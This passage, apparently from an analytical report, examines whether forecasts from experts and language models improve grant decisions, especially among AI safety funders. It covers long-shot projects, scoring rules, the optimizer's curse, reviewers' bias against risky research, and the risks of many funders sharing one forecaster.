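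Funders can also misjudge the value of a success by much more than its probability. GiveWell expected its first $17 million for New Incentives, which pays small sums to Nigerian families who vaccinate their children, to prevent about 4,000 deaths. It now estimates about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected. That revision doubled the grant's estimated value, whereas raising a forecast from 50% to 60% increases expected value by only a fifth. GiveWell made this error on a programme with far better data than most AI safety research has.

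GiveWell has also bought forecasts on broader questions. When the US government began cutting foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell (2025) asked several groups how much it would spend on health aid. GiveWell also gave Claude notes from conversations and internal messages and asked it for estimates. The table shows the forecasts for the 2026 financial year.

| Forecaster | Spending as a share of 2024 |
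|---|---|
| External experts | 52% |
| Superforecasters | 52% |
| GiveWell staff | 36% |
| Metaculus (four people) | 71% |
| Claude | 68% |

Claude was much more optimistic than the staff whose notes it had read. GiveWell described its estimates as experimental, put little weight on any of the numbers, and mainly concluded that large cuts were plausible. GiveWell (2025) later cited the 50% figure on a podcast about making grants during the cuts, so the forecasts were part of its planning. But staff already expected severe cuts, and GiveWell names no grant that it would have decided differently without the forecasts.

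In April 2025, GiveWell tried using forecasts to check an important estimate, that water chlorination reduces deaths among children under five by 6–11%. *Soliciting Expert Forecasts on the Mortality Effect of Water Chlorination* describes a $200,808 grant to the Forecasting Research Institute to survey about 95 people on what a trial in Nigeria would find. Before starting, GiveWell gave a 40% chance that the experts' combined forecast would differ from its best guess by at least 20%, and a 20% chance that it would differ by at least 50%. Writing down such odds before buying a forecast is sensible, because a forecast that is very unlikely to differ from the funder's view is not worth much. In 2026, the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people predict the results of studies, hosted a survey on the same question in partnership with GiveWell.

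### AI tools at Coefficient Giving

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving was using AI for much of the work that leads up to a grant. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) gives three examples. Abhi Kumar, who works on farm animal welfare, built "Grant Copilot", an add-on for Claude that gathers information about a possible grantee, drafts the write-up and helps the grantmaker prepare for a manager's questions. Dylan Matthews built a web app that turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness estimate. Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher, uses teams of AI agents to write detailed research reports, and says this has made his work five to ten times faster.

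Coefficient Giving left the judgements to people. Grant Copilot is meant to let the grantmaker concentrate on the decision, and a grant investigator has to review the app's estimates. Webster warns that models can lack important context, that they write poorly, and that people can feel faster when they are only producing more text. The evidence for the tools is staff members' own impressions of how much time they save. Webster does not compare the grants that staff made with and without them.

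None of the three is described as a tool for forecasting whether a grant will succeed. But a rough cost-effectiveness estimate often multiplies the chance of success by the value of success. If a model drafts the calculation, its forecast may become part of the decision without anyone labeling it a forecast or recording it to check later. Coefficient Giving could fix this with little effort by saving the probabilities in each draft along with the reviewer's changes. After a few years, it would know whether the changes had improved the estimates.

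No AI safety funder is publicly known to use model forecasts to decide its grants, although a private donor could do so without announcing it. Stanford Impact Labs and the "la Caixa" Foundation, which work in other fields, come closest. They use models to help sort proposals, but people make the final choices.

### The dispute over whether forecasts help

In 2026, a trader who had once ranked first on the prediction market site Manifold argued that donors should stop funding forecasting. The trader estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on it. In the trader's view, forecasting had produced platforms, tournaments and software, but hardly any cases in which a forecast had clearly led to a better decision, while other causes had got hens out of cages or protected families from malaria. The trader thought people kept funding forecasting because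 it is enjoyable and part of the movement's culture. If forecasts were really useful, the trader argued, organisations would be spending the money on answers to important questions instead of on more platforms.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that its work had informed important decisions but that much of the evidence was confidential. He argued that forecasts of AI progress already influence careers and policy, and that donors should judge forecasting research as they judge think tanks, whose effects are also hard to trace. He shared some of the trader's concerns and said he was unsure whether the field would have enough impact. Another commenter objected that research can inform a decision without improving it. That is right, and evidence that only funders can see doesn't help anyone else settle the question. Rosenberg's institute also depends on the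 funding under dispute.

An economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform gave a more concrete reply, saying that forecasts can help researchers design experiments. Before running a trial, researchers have to guess the size of the effect to decide how many people to include. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so if forecasters expect chlorination to reduce deaths by 6% when the researchers had hoped for 12%, the trial needs about four times as many children. A funder who learned this in advance could enlarge the trial or decline to pay for one that was too small to detect the likely effect. The forecast would then have a definite role in the decision, unlike a probability at the end of a grant write-up. But the economist admitted that researchers had only just begun to hear of the idea.

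The economist also argued that language models are making forecasts much cheaper and easier to get. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid $144,000 for superforecasters' answers to the six questions about aid, or $24,000 per question, while FutureSearch's forecasts cost about $3 per project. If improving the decision on a typical grant is worth $30,000, forecasts that cost $24,000 each have to improve four decisions in five to pay for themselves, while $3 forecasts have to improve only one in 10,000. If a grantmaker also spends $50 worth of time reading each $3 forecast, the forecasts still have to improve only about one decision in 570.

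The low cost of a model's forecasts weakens the complaint that forecasting wastes money, but it doesn't show that forecasts improve grant decisions. Any benefit has to be weighed against the harm from bad forecasts, since a confident but wrong one could lead a grantmaker to drop a good project. A funder that ignored its investigators' forecasts might also ignore a model's.

There is almost no public evidence that a forecast has improved a funding decision. Neither Open Philanthropy nor GiveWell has published a case in which a forecast of a grant's success changed the decision about whether to fund it and the change proved right. According to Prieto's slides, some staff doubted the value of writing predictions, partly because the predictions were disconnected from decisions. This was largely because investigators wrote them into a document recommending the grant, when they already favoured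 it. Writing predictions may still have helped managers understand what an investigator meant by "likely" and given everyone something to check later, but nobody has measured those benefits.

These records therefore can't show what would happen if a forecast arrived earlier, before the grantmaker had formed a view. The economist was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. A similar trial for research grants could give grantmakers a language model's forecast for a random half of the proposals. Within months, the funder could see how often the forecasts changed decisions. To learn whether the changes were improvements, the funder would have to follow the rejected projects as well as the funded ones, which neither Open Philanthropy's database nor GiveWell's lookbacks have done.

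## Long shots

Suppose a funder can make five grants of equal size and has six proposals. Five are legible projects, whose success would be easy to describe, date and check from public records. The sixth is a long shot, a project that is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did. None of the six would succeed without a grant.

| Invented project | Value of success | Chance of success | Expected value |
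|---|---|---|---|
| Legible project A | 1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Legible project B | 1 | 55% | 0.55 |
| Legible project C | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Legible project D | 1 | 45% | 0.45 |
| Legible project E | 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Long shot, on a high estimate | 100 | 2% | 2.00 |
| Long shot, on a low estimate | 100 | 0.2% | 0.20 |

A funder who ranks the proposals by probability would choose the five legible projects, which have a total expected value of 2.5. Without project E, the other four contribute 2.1. Replacing E with the long shot raises the total to 4.1 if the long shot has a 2% chance of success, but lowers it to 2.3 if the chance is 0.2%. The break-even chance is 0.4%, which is E's expected value of 0.40 divided by the long shot's value of 100. A funder ranking by probability would reject the long shot at either 2% or 0.2%. They would reject it even at 39%, when its expected value would be 39,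 compared with 2.5 for the five legible projects together.

Even when the long shot is the better choice, the funder will usually end up with fewer successes. With a 2% chance of success, it fails 49 times out of 50, which leaves an average of 2.1 successes instead of 2.5. A funder who backed one such project in every round would need 35 rounds for a better-than-even chance of at least one of them succeeding.

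### Accuracy scores at low probabilities

The right choice depends on whether the long shot's chance is closer to 2% or 0.2%, but that difference has almost no effect on a forecaster's Brier score. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for the error. Forecasting 2% when the true probability is 0.2% adds a penalty of 0.018², or about 0.0003. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, about 30 times as much, although that error would not change any of the five grants. The 95% interval for the Cassi system's advantage over the market on ForecastBench was 0.034 wide, so a penalty of 0.0003 would be too small to detect in a test like that.

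A good Brier score is therefore little evidence that a forecaster's smallest probabilities are accurate, and a correction that improves the score can make those probabilities less accurate. For example, the correction that Alur and colleagues apply would lower the long shot's probability from 2% to 0.12%, which is below the break-even point.

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. If a long shot succeeds, a forecaster who said 2% scores 3.9 and one who said 0.2% scores 6.2. Their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.960 and 0.996. The next table compares the average penalty for three errors.

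| Stated chance | True chance | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0204 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.0003 | 0.0136 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.0003 | 0.0282 |

The logarithmic score also penalises underrating a long shot about twice as heavily as overrating it, which is closer to the funder's potential losses. In the five-grant example, rejecting a long shot with a 2% chance loses 1.6 units of expected value, while funding one with a 0.2% chance loses only 0.2.

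Neither score solves the shortage of evidence. If a forecaster gives many separate long shots a 2% chance each, rejecting that figure at the usual 5% level takes 149 failures and no successes, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. Even if the true chance is only 0.2%, there is a 26% probability that at least one of the 149 will succeed, in which case they would not be enough to reject the 2% figure. Coefficient Giving made just over 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. About three-quarters of them would have had to be long shots to provide 149 cases, and some of the results might take a decade to arrive.

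A success is more informative than a failure. One success in the first 25 attempts would be enough to reject a 0.2% chance of success. But if the true chance is 2%, the probability of at least one success in those 25 attempts is only about 40%.

Splitting a long shot into steps would provide evidence of a forecaster's accuracy sooner. Three steps with a 27% chance each give an overall chance of about 2%, while three steps with a 13% chance each give about 0.2%. Forecasting 27% for a step when the true chance is 13% adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score, 60 times as much as forecasting 2% for the whole project when the true chance is 0.2%. If ten projects in a row failed at the first step, that would be enough to reject the 27% forecast. But only projects that pass the first step reach the second, and very few reach the third. A forecaster could build up a good record on first steps,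 such as whether a team produces a working prototype, without anyone learning whether it can judge the last one.

### Inflated values and the optimizer's curse

The long shot's value of 100 is also an estimate, and a funder who picks the project with the highest estimate should expect that estimate to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. If three options are all worth exactly zero, an analyst might estimate each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three usually has a positive error, and on average it is 0.85 too high.

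The optimizer's curse is smaller when the options truly differ in value, but it doesn't disappear. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.

The disappointment also grows with the number of options. When the options are all equally good, the highest of 10 estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 too high. AI forecasters are cheap enough for a funder to compare hundreds of proposals instead of a handful, so error is likely to account for more of the winning proposal's estimate.

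Long shots are especially likely to be overrated in a ranking because estimates of their value are the least certain. A funder can estimate the value of a new dataset fairly closely by looking at similar datasets, but an estimate for a theory meant to make all future AI systems trustworthy could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. If both kinds of project are ranked together, those with the largest overestimates will tend to reach the top.

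Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The funder starts from what comparable projects are usually worth and moves only part of the way towards the new estimate, moving less when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose comparable long shots are worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and estimates of their value typically err by 40. If a new project is estimated to be worth 100, the funder should move 20² ÷ (20² + 40²) = 0.2 of the way from 10 to 100, which gives 28.

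With a value of 28, the long shot's break-even chance rises from 0.4% to 1.4%. At a 2% chance, it is still a better choice than project E, but the portfolio's total falls from 4.1 to 2.66. The 2% needs a similar adjustment, since the funder probably noticed this project partly because its forecast was high for a long shot. If the adjusted chance is 1%, the total falls to 2.38 and project E is the better choice.

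These starting figures are invented, and a real funder would struggle to find better ones. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much true values vary partly from the options being compared. That works well when the analyst later learns what many of the options were worth, but AI safety funders have hardly any such results for long shots. The normal distribution may also be a poor fit. If most projects achieve nothing and a few achieve thousands of times more than the rest, the formula will shrink the estimate for a truly exceptional project far too much.

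### Hits-based giving

"Hits-based giving", which Holden Karnofsky set out for Open Philanthropy in 2016, is based on the belief that a few projects matter far more than the rest. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and he considered them equally good. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails.

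Karnofsky based this partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crops that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such stories may reflect survivorship bias, because nobody has counted the failures alongside them. He replied that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists, so the hits don't come from a vast number of attempts. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that hits are too rare to matter, but it doesn't show that the donors could tell which of their projects would succeed.

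Several of his principles conflict with choosing grants by their probability of success. Under them, Open Philanthropy would not look for a high chance of success, require strong evidence or defer to expert opinion. It would also try not to favour grants that were easy to justify in writing. In his ideal case, a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply is excited about someone whose approach few others appreciate. An AI forecaster that relies on public pages will find little to support such a project, and may find experts who dismiss it.

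A low forecast would not bother a hits-based funder, provided it was roughly right. Such a funder disagrees with Smith and Winkler about how far to trust the estimate of a project's value. Karnofsky recommended considering how much a project could achieve if it fully reached its long-term goals, and using that as a rough guide to its importance. But best-case estimates are the most likely to mislead a funder who picks the project with the largest one. Karnofsky relied on expertise to guard against this, which helps only if it makes the estimates more accurate and doesn't just make the funder more confident in them.

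Coefficient Giving listed hits-based giving among the ideas still central to its grantmaking. Its forecasting record doesn't show whether the approach works, because a grant can meet several milestones without producing a hit.

### How science funders treat risky research

If human reviewers undervalue risky work, a forecaster could improve on them without being especially good at judging long shots. Most of the evidence on whether reviewers do undervalue it comes from medical research.

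*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure. The NIH grants in the comparison had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. The study found that Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with NIH grants, and that they moved into new lines of research.

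The comparison used statistical matching because the funding wasn't assigned at random. Howard Hughes may have chosen scientists who were already about to do exceptional work, even if their publication records didn't show it. The two funders also differ in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about forecasts tied to near-term milestones, because funding based on them would resemble the NIH system more than the Howard Hughes one.

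More recently, Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles between 1980 and 2015 to see which scientists won renewal (*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, 2025). They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it had produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

| Measure of risk | Gap in renewal rate, percentage points | Relative decline |
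|---|---|---|
| Papers that were either great successes or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| A change of direction from the scientist's earlier work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Topics unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Only scientists who had already won a grant could apply for renewal, so the figures don't include any penalty on first applications. Azoulay and Greenblatt report in their revised abstract that the penalty was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research.

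A lower renewal rate for risky projects may be justified, because some of them deserve to end. Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty may be too large, partly because patents cited papers from renewed risky grants more often than papers from renewed safe ones. That suggests reviewers held risky work to a higher standard. But the comparison uses averages, and a few very successful risky projects could raise the average even if those that narrowly missed renewal had little value.

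Risk is also different from novelty. In the same data, grants for more novel work had higher renewal rates. In an earlier experiment, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals at a university and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Both results can be true, because the experiment studied new proposals, while NIH's renewal panels reviewed novel work that had already won funding once and had some results to show.

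Novel work can also take longer to gain recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied papers that drew on unusual combinations of earlier research. These papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years. FutureSearch's trial gives projects 29 months to win outside uptake. Some of the most valuable projects would probably miss a deadline that short and be counted as failures, however accurate the forecasts were.

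Reviewers seem to give more weight to possible failure than to possible success. *Peer review* (2022) describes an experiment in which scientists scored proposals using mock reviewer comments written to vary the risks and weaknesses. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the strengths did.

Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, observed something similar at a large drug company whose leaders had set up an internal fund for breakthrough ideas. Twelve teams presented their projects online in August 2020. Employees in the audience, mostly scientists with doctorates, scored each project from 1 to 5 on transformational potential, breadth, feasibility, team and the time needed for a prototype. The organisers told them that transformational potential counted three times as much as breadth or time. After each session of four projects, each employee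 divided 100 hypothetical dollars among the four, with their own overall scores on screen.

People gave less money to projects with uneven scores than to projects that scored equally well overall but were average on everything. The gap was largest for ideas that seemed transformational but slow. A project that scored 5 for transformational potential and 1 for speed received $9.50 less than its overall score implied, a shortfall equal to 38% of the $25 that the average project received.

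The evaluators may have had good reason for this apparent bias against long shots. The organisers' formula added the scores, but expected value is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success. Scores of 5 and 1 have the same sum as 3 and 3, but the products are 5 and 9, so multiplying favours the balanced project. However, a scale from 1 to 5 can't represent a project worth 100 times as much as another. Anyone who used such a scale to judge the proposals in the five-grant example couldn't record why the long shot deserved money.

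Krieger and Nanda have no data on how the projects turned out, and only 61 people completed the allocation. The company's selection panel was also less cautious than the audience. One of the four projects it funded ranked ninth in overall score but third for transformational potential.

Averaging reviewers' scores is also a problem for unusual ideas, which tend to divide opinion. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, in *Choose Your Moments* (2023), found that scientists typically preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed more, and that this preference was strongest among those who knew the most about a proposal's subject. Accounting for this preference would change the decision for about a tenth of projects near the funding line.

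Disagreement among reviewers makes a long shot more valuable when a cheap first stage can show who is right, because the funder can then stop early or invest more. Without such a stage, if half the reviewers give a grant a 4% chance and half give it none, its value is the same as if they had all said 2%. AI forecasters usually report one number averaged over several runs, so a funder who wants to measure disagreement would need to ask for the separate estimates. Estimates from several runs of one model will probably vary less than those from several experts, and the variation may be only noise.

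### AI breakthroughs that forecasters thought unlikely

AI research offers a rare chance to compare small probabilities with events that happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about the future of AI, climate technology and various threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. On four AI questions, the participants gave these probabilities to what later happened:

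| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers at the end of 2024, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes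 remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He was more optimistic than most forecasters. One of his explanations is that he forecast a rate of progress about halfway between the slower rate before 2024 and the faster rate since, but the faster rate continued.

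People remember these forecasts because the events happened, so they don't show that forecasters generally underrate breakthroughs. A fair test would take everything that forecasters rated at around 2% and count how often it happened. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that assumed nothing would change beat individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

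The four AI misses in the table are not independent either, since one mistaken belief about the speed of progress could have caused them all. Shorter-range forecasts have also done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at predictions made about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

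Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, "AI 2027", which predicted very fast progress. By their measures, AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July update raised that estimate to about 75%. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, such as growth in computing power. Because forecasters' errors depended heavily on the subject, a funder can't correct them by raising every small probability.

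A forecast can also be accurate and still mislead a funder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 figure was so low because the question required the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution, and its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Mayland was pleased to find this detail because it let him give a probability near zero, which would help his Brier score.

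His 2% forecast will almost certainly receive an excellent score of 0.0004, even though AI solved one of the problems in 2026. A donor deciding whether to back research on AI mathematicians would have learned from it about the prize committee's timetable but very little about the mathematics. Strict criteria similarly lowered the forecasts in FutureSearch's grant trial. The risk is greater for long shots, because a funder who expects a low probability is less likely to ask why it is so low.

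Even the forecasts that look worst in hindsight could have led to good grants. If the Olympiad result had been the long shot in the five-grant example, it would have needed a probability of only 0.4% to break even. The superforecasters gave it 2.3%, nearly six times that, and every other forecast in the table was higher. A funder who multiplied any of these probabilities by the project's value of 100 would have correctly funded it, while one who ranked projects by probability would have rejected it even at the specialists' 8.6%.

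### Asking a model for both probability and value

A language model could therefore favour long shots more than a cautious panel does, if the funder asked it for both the probability and the value of success and used software to multiply the two. The evaluators at the drug company moved money away from uneven projects even though they could see their own scores. A formula would not apply that penalty. A model also has no reputation to protect, whereas Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that officials who hand out public money may feel pressure to report steady success. The model could also use a scale with no upper limit, so its estimates could show that one project is worth 100 times as much as another.

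Dylan Matthews's cost-effectiveness app at Coefficient Giving shows that producing cost-effectiveness estimates with a language model is technically easy. No published study appears to have tested whether such estimates pick better long shots than people do. The existing evidence concerns probabilities, not the value of success. Most long shots fail, so a model's estimate that success would be worth 100 units usually can't be tested.

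The model might also copy reviewers' caution about risky proposals. Thelwall and colleagues judged models by how closely their scores matched human scores. If a funder selects or trains a model that way and reviewers mark down risky proposals, the model will mark them down too. Asking for probability and value separately avoids this problem only if neither answer simply reflects an overall impression of quality.

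Another bias, models' tendency to make forecasts too close to 50%, could have the opposite effect, because it probably makes their smallest probabilities too high. If the correction used by Alur and colleagues were exactly right for grants, an uncorrected model would forecast a 2.7% chance for a project whose true chance was 0.2%. In the five-grant example, the funder would back the long shot and do worse as a result.

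Overestimating all long shots equally would do limited harm if the model still ranked them correctly. The greater danger is that it gives nearly all of them the same small probability. Multiplying that probability by value would then rank the proposals by claimed value alone, and the money would go to whichever applicant described the most spectacular success. The optimizer's curse would then be at its worst. Someone other than the applicant should therefore estimate the value, and the funder should reduce that estimate before multiplying.

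FutureSearch's trial can't show how a model handles long shots. It collected only probabilities, reported them as whole percentages, and had no forecast below 7%. With that rounding, 0.2% and the break-even chance of 0.4% would both appear as zero. Asking for odds, such as 1 in 50 or 1 in 500, would at least allow answers precise enough to distinguish the two.

A funder could test whether those odds contain any information by submitting 20 serious long shots together with 20 hopeless proposals. The hopeless ones would sound just as ambitious but contain flaws that a specialist would recognise. At FutureSearch's price, the forecasts would cost about $120. If the model also gave the hopeless proposals odds of around 1 in 50, the funder would know not to use the model's small probabilities in its calculations. A clear gap between the two groups would be encouraging, but it would show only that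 the model can spot bad ideas, which is easier than telling a 2% chance from a 0.2% one.

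## Many funders using the same forecaster

When one funder turns down a project, the applicant can try another. This especially helps unusual projects, because the second funder may see merit in an idea the first disliked. But if both funders rely on the same model forecast, the second application will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

Suppose ten funders consider a good but unusual project, and each has a 70% chance of rejecting it. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. If they all follow one shared score, the chance is 70%. Each funder is equally accurate in both cases, so none could detect the difference by checking its own record.

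A shared score also gives bad projects fewer chances to be funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of accepting a bad project, at least one of ten independent funders will accept it 65% of the time, compared with 10% under a shared score. With 20 good projects and 80 bad ones, independent funders would on average support about 19 good projects and 52 bad ones, while a shared score would let through 6 good and 8 bad. The independent funders do more good overall only if the net benefit of a good project is more than about 3.3 times the net loss from a bad grant. A hits-based funder would accept that trade, but a funder who worries that some grants could do serious harm might not.

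### Counting independent opinions

Herding means that many funders back the same projects because they rely on the same signals. One way to measure the loss of variety is to ask how many independent opinions a group of similar opinions is worth. If there are N opinions with equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the effective number of independent opinions is

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r).

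Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance of the error by n, but averaging N correlated ones divides it only by the number the formula gives.

For ten funders with r = 0.2, the effective number is 10 ÷ 2.8, or 3.6. With r = 0.8, it is 10 ÷ 8.2, or 1.2. Adding more funders hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second.

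Funders usually decide separately instead of averaging their opinions, so the chance that they all reject a project needs its own calculation. In a simple model, the ten funders share one judgement with probability r and otherwise judge independently.

| Correlation (r) | Effective number of opinions | Chance that all ten reject the unusual project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 16% |
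| 0.8 | 1.2 | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

The more weight funders give a shared forecaster, the more it raises the correlation between them. Suppose the grantmakers' own judgements are as accurate as the forecast, and independent of it and of one another. If every funder gives the forecast a quarter of the weight, the correlation between funders is 0.1, and ten funders count as 5.3 independent ones. At half the weight, the correlation is 0.5 and they count as 1.8.

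Any one funder still does best by giving the forecast half the weight, since averaging two equally good opinions halves the variance of that funder's error. But the ten funders' average judgement is most accurate when each gives the forecast a weight of only one-eleventh, because the forecast is one opinion among eleven. A funder trying to improve its own decisions will therefore rely on the forecast much more than is good for the group.

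### When a more accurate forecaster makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved a stronger result about hiring. Two firms each rank the same candidates using either their own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would be better off if neither used it.

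An invented example with two funders shows how this can happen. There are three projects, one worth 1 and the others worth almost nothing. The funders' own lists are independent, and each puts the good project first 57% of the time. The shared list does so 60% of the time. (For each wrongly ordered pair, the calculation divides a list's probability by 2 if it is a funder's own and by 2.2 if it is the shared one.) The table shows the average value a funder obtains.

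| | Other funder uses its own list | Other funder uses the shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Funder uses its own list | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Funder uses the shared list | 0.463 | 0.438 |

In either column, a funder does better by switching to the shared list. But if both funders switch, each gets 0.438 instead of 0.442. The shared list puts the good project last 12.4% of the time, and then neither funder supports it. Two funders with their own lists both miss it only 11.6% of the time.

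The loss in this example is about 1%, and it disappears if the shared list puts the good project first at least 62% of the time. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. One is about 4%, and in another example, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The paradox therefore matters most when the shared forecaster is only slightly better than the people it replaces.

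The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when the firm choosing before it uses a less accurate ranking, since that leaves better candidates behind. Both conditions hold for some standard models of ranking errors, including the one in the example above, but not for all. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as the first.

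The differences between grants and the hiring model mostly weaken the paradox. Two firms can't hire the same person, but several funders can split the cost of a project and spend what they save on the next one. The firms in the model also care only about their own hires, while safety funders mostly want good projects to be funded, whoever pays. Funders who understood the problem could agree that some of them would keep using their own judgement, as long as they knew which forecaster each funder was using.

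In another respect, grants are more exposed than hiring. Firms in the model move down the list until they have filled their jobs, so a candidate ranked third still has a chance. If funders using the same forecaster all reject projects below a fixed score, a project that falls short gets nothing from any of them, even if they have money left.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved that when each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the total value is still at least half of what the best combination of advice would achieve. This holds for any number of firms, provided every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A list ordered by probability of success would fail this condition for long shots like the one in the five-grant example. If the sources violate the condition badly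 enough, the loss has no limit.

### How similar the models' errors are

Funders could try to avoid these problems by using different language models, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably match more often than that. Worryingly, the more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

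Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of the applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person from a group of applicants whom people had rated. The firms made their worst hires when they all used the same model and their best when they used the newest models from several companies. The newest models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy made up for the loss of variety.

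*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly language models' errors correlate when they forecast world events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 questions from Metaculus, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast. When an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely has an error in the same direction. If two forecasters gave exactly the right probability for every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither had made a mistake.

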